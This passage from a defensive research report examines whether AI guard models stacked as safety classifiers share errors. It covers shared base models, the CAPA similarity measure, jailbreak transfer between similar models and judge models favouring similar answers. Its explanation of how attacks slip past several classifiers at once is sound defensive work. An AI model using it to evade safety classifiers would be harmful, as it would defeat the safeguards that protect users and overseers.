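According to Wu and colleagues, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B and NVIDIA's NemotronGuard both started from Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard started from Qwen3, as did *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a small guard model for Russian and English. NVIDIA's first Aegis models began as copies of Llama Guard, as *GuardReasoner* notes, so they inherited Meta's safety training along with the base model.

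Guard models built on the same base model can still behave differently. LlamaGuard-3 8B and NemotronGuard share a base model, but LlamaGuard-3 8B scored much higher on the encoded prompts in Wu and colleagues' tests. This gap shows that later training makes a substantial difference, although the scores don't reveal how many prompts both models missed.

A guard model can also come from the same family as the model it protects. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 and the Llama 4 models have the same tokenizer, which splits text into units for processing, and the same component for reading images. A request that exploits a weakness in either component might affect both the guard and the protected model. Being from the same family could also help the guard detect attacks, since an attack only works if the protected model can interpret the request, and a similar guard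 is more likely to interpret it too.

### Agreement on wrong answers

These causes are hard to separate using guard models alone, because few such models exist and most differ in several ways at once. Researchers have much more data on general language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

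| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added agreement if the models share a company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added agreement if they share an architecture | 7.6 points | – |
| Added agreement if both are unusually accurate | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

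The last three rows come from a statistical model that estimates each effect while holding the others constant. "Unusually accurate" means one standard deviation above the average. On the HELM leaderboard, accuracy raised agreement about six times as much as sharing a company did, though Kim and colleagues lacked consistent information on architecture for that leaderboard. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing both company and architecture raised agreement more than accuracy did.

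Models from different vendors can give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

Their hiring experiment resembles a veto more closely, because an applicant whom every firm rejects is like an attack that every classifier allows. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants fitted the job badly and deserved every rejection, so shared errors account for only part of the 20%.

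### The CAPA measure of similarity

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are both right. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to correct for this:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, right or wrong, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If every question has k options, and the models on average give the correct one probabilities a₁ and a₂, then:

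c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA is 0 for independent models and at most 1. A negative value means that the models agree less often than independent ones would.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with complete confidence, and each gets 70 right. They are both right on 55 questions and both wrong on 15, and they choose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15. The observed agreement is 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65, and the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. CAPA is therefore 0.13/0.48, or 0.27. If they had chosen the same wrong option on all 15, CAPA would be 0.38.

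Because every missed attack is a wrong "allow", Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for any pair of safety classifiers. CAPA is still informative because it also depends on how often the errors fall on the same inputs. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, including 5% that both miss, the observed agreement is 0.90, the expected agreement is 0.82, and CAPA and the error correlation φ are both 0.44. The two measures are equal whenever the miss rates are equal, and otherwise CAPA is closer to zero. CAPA therefore adds little to φ for yes-or-no verdicts.

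### Judges and more capable models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test language models as judges. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation arose because the similar models were also more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

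In one case, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model). A language model that labels training data or grades attacks may also miss errors it would make itself.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it. These results agree with those of Kim and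 colleagues, but the two studies are not independent evidence because both use answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Classifiers whose errors are more correlated can still fail together less often if each one is more accurate. Two classifiers that each miss 20% of attacks, with φ at 0.3, both miss 8.8%. If each misses only 5%, both miss 3.1% even with φ at 0.6. The second classifier adds less in the more accurate pair, where it catches 38% of the first one's misses, compared with 56% in the other pair. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms did best at hiring the most suitable applicants when they used the newest models, even though those models were more correlated. Choosing a weak classifier because it is unusual can therefore be a mistake.

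### Errors in forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from different companies. The models estimated the probability of an event for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error was the estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 across the three pairs of models. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

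Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But the calculation can give a high correlation even when the models share no bias, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to human forecasters on the same questions.

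The averages give clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the likelihood of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests several possible causes, including overlapping internet text, similar training on human preferences and similar architectures, but did not test them separately.

### Similar representations and attacks that transfer

An attack developed against one model transfers when it works against another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests.

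They measured how similarly two models represent text by running 10,000 harmless prompts through each. Within each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of links that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the links are identical in both models, the score is 1.

When two models had a high similarity score, an attack's strength against one was always a good predictor of its success against the other. Similarity and attack transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But attacks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models, so a low score doesn't guarantee different weaknesses.

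Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained a model from one family on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the first model's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in two others. In all three pairs, attacks that worked on the newly trained model became more successful against the model it had imitated. This was true of both known attacks and attacks developed for the newly trained model.

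Imitating another model's harmless answers was therefore enough to make attacks transfer better. This may be a concern for guard models, since their developers often use text from a few large models. However, the experiment used chat models that write long answers. A guard model usually gives a short verdict, and training it to do so may change which attacks succeed. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers as a defence, because an operator can inspect and update them without changing the protected model.

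### Faulty questions and hard attacks

Some apparent errors in these studies are mistakes in the answer key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks that Goel and colleagues used. All 37 models missed the same 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. For six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer.

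Faulty questions explain the most extreme agreement but probably not the general pattern. Bradley considers them exceptional, and even the least similar pair of models chose the same wrong option about three standard deviations more often than random choice would predict. But random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this or for differences in difficulty between questions.

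In safety classification, disputed requests correspond to faulty questions, and hard attacks correspond to tempting wrong options. Alotaibi and Ahmed's work on behaviour difficulty showed how much of an apparent correlation can come from hard cases. The studies of question answering therefore indicate that guard models are likely to share errors, but can't be used to estimate how many attacks will get past a particular pair.

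### Changing the data while keeping the model fixed

A direct test of shared training data would change only the data. Chang and colleagues came close to this by training 150 small models. Separate pretraining runs had a much larger effect than different pretraining data on which adversarial prompts worked. But all the models had the same safety training, and none was a guard model.

When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a guard model's training data, the model became more permissive and allowed some borderline texts it had previously flagged. Two guard models trained on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples would disagree on such texts, but mainly because one is stricter. If the stricter model flags nearly everything the permissive one flags, the permissive one adds almost nothing to a system in which either model can block a text.

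Anthropic's combination of a probe and a guard model suggests that classifiers trained on the same examples can still differ if they use different signals.

A researcher could separate the effects of data and base model by training nine guard models, one for each combination of three base models and three sets of attack examples. All nine would need the same policy and the same limit on false refusals. The researcher would then compare how often both models miss the same attack in pairs that share only the data and in pairs that share only the base model, to see which matters more. The test attacks would have to include some classes missing from all three training sets, since those are the most likely to defeat all nine models.

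### Training classifiers to differ

Developers could also train the members of a stack to complement one another, either by boosting or by training two classifiers together with a penalty whenever both miss the same attack. Penalising all agreement would make the classifiers worse, because good classifiers should agree on most inputs. In 2025, Goel and colleagues described making models less similar without harming their abilities as an open problem.

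Current methods of choosing examples for labelling don't encourage classifiers to make different errors. After an early round of training, IBM asked people to label 1,000 examples on which Granite Guardian's predictions were least certain, which helps the model with those uncertain cases. To build a complementary classifier, the developer could instead find attacks that the first classifier allows with high confidence and train the second on them.

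A training penalty can act only on attacks in the training data. Two classifiers might learn to miss different known attacks and still miss the same new one. They might also make different errors on a fixed list of prompts but fail together when an attacker searches for a prompt that gets past both. Success on fixed prompts would therefore be weak evidence that this kind of training works, just as it was weak evidence for Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe.

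The relevant test is an adaptive attack on the assembled pair. The same attack should also be run on a pair trained without the penalty but with the same base models, data and false-refusal rate. If the attacker needs more attempts against the penalized pair but eventually succeeds just as often, the penalty has made attacks harder without reducing the set of inputs that both classifiers miss.

### What to specify beyond a different vendor

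A rule that required only different vendors would accept LlamaGuard-3 8B and NemotronGuard as a diverse pair, although both started from Llama 3.1. It would reject Anthropic's probe and guard model because one company built both. A more useful rule would specify the following differences:

- **Base model.** Each guard model should start from a separate pretraining run. Different sizes or pruned versions of one model should not count as separate. At least one classifier should also have a different base from the protected model.
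- **Attack examples.** Developers should disclose where their examples came from, including those inherited from earlier versions and the published lists of attack methods they used. Each classifier should learn from some sources that the others did not use.
- **Helper models.** The same language model should not generate, select or label the training examples for every classifier, or grade the final test. People should check a sample of the labels.
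- **Signal.** At least one classifier should use information that the others don't receive, such as the protected model's activations.

All classifiers should use the same written policy, and someone who did not write it should look for harmful requests it fails to cover.

Operators can't fully check from published information whether classifiers share a base model, training examples or labellers. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard names the base model but does not describe the training examples or identify who labelled them. A rule requiring independent classifiers would have to make developers disclose these details, at least to an auditor, or rely on tests of how often the classifiers fail together.

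Tests for shared errors need new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten guard models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, possibly because developers had trained on the benchmark prompts or close copies. Classifiers that have learned the same public prompts will all catch them, so a test that reuses those prompts would underestimate how many attacks all the classifiers miss.
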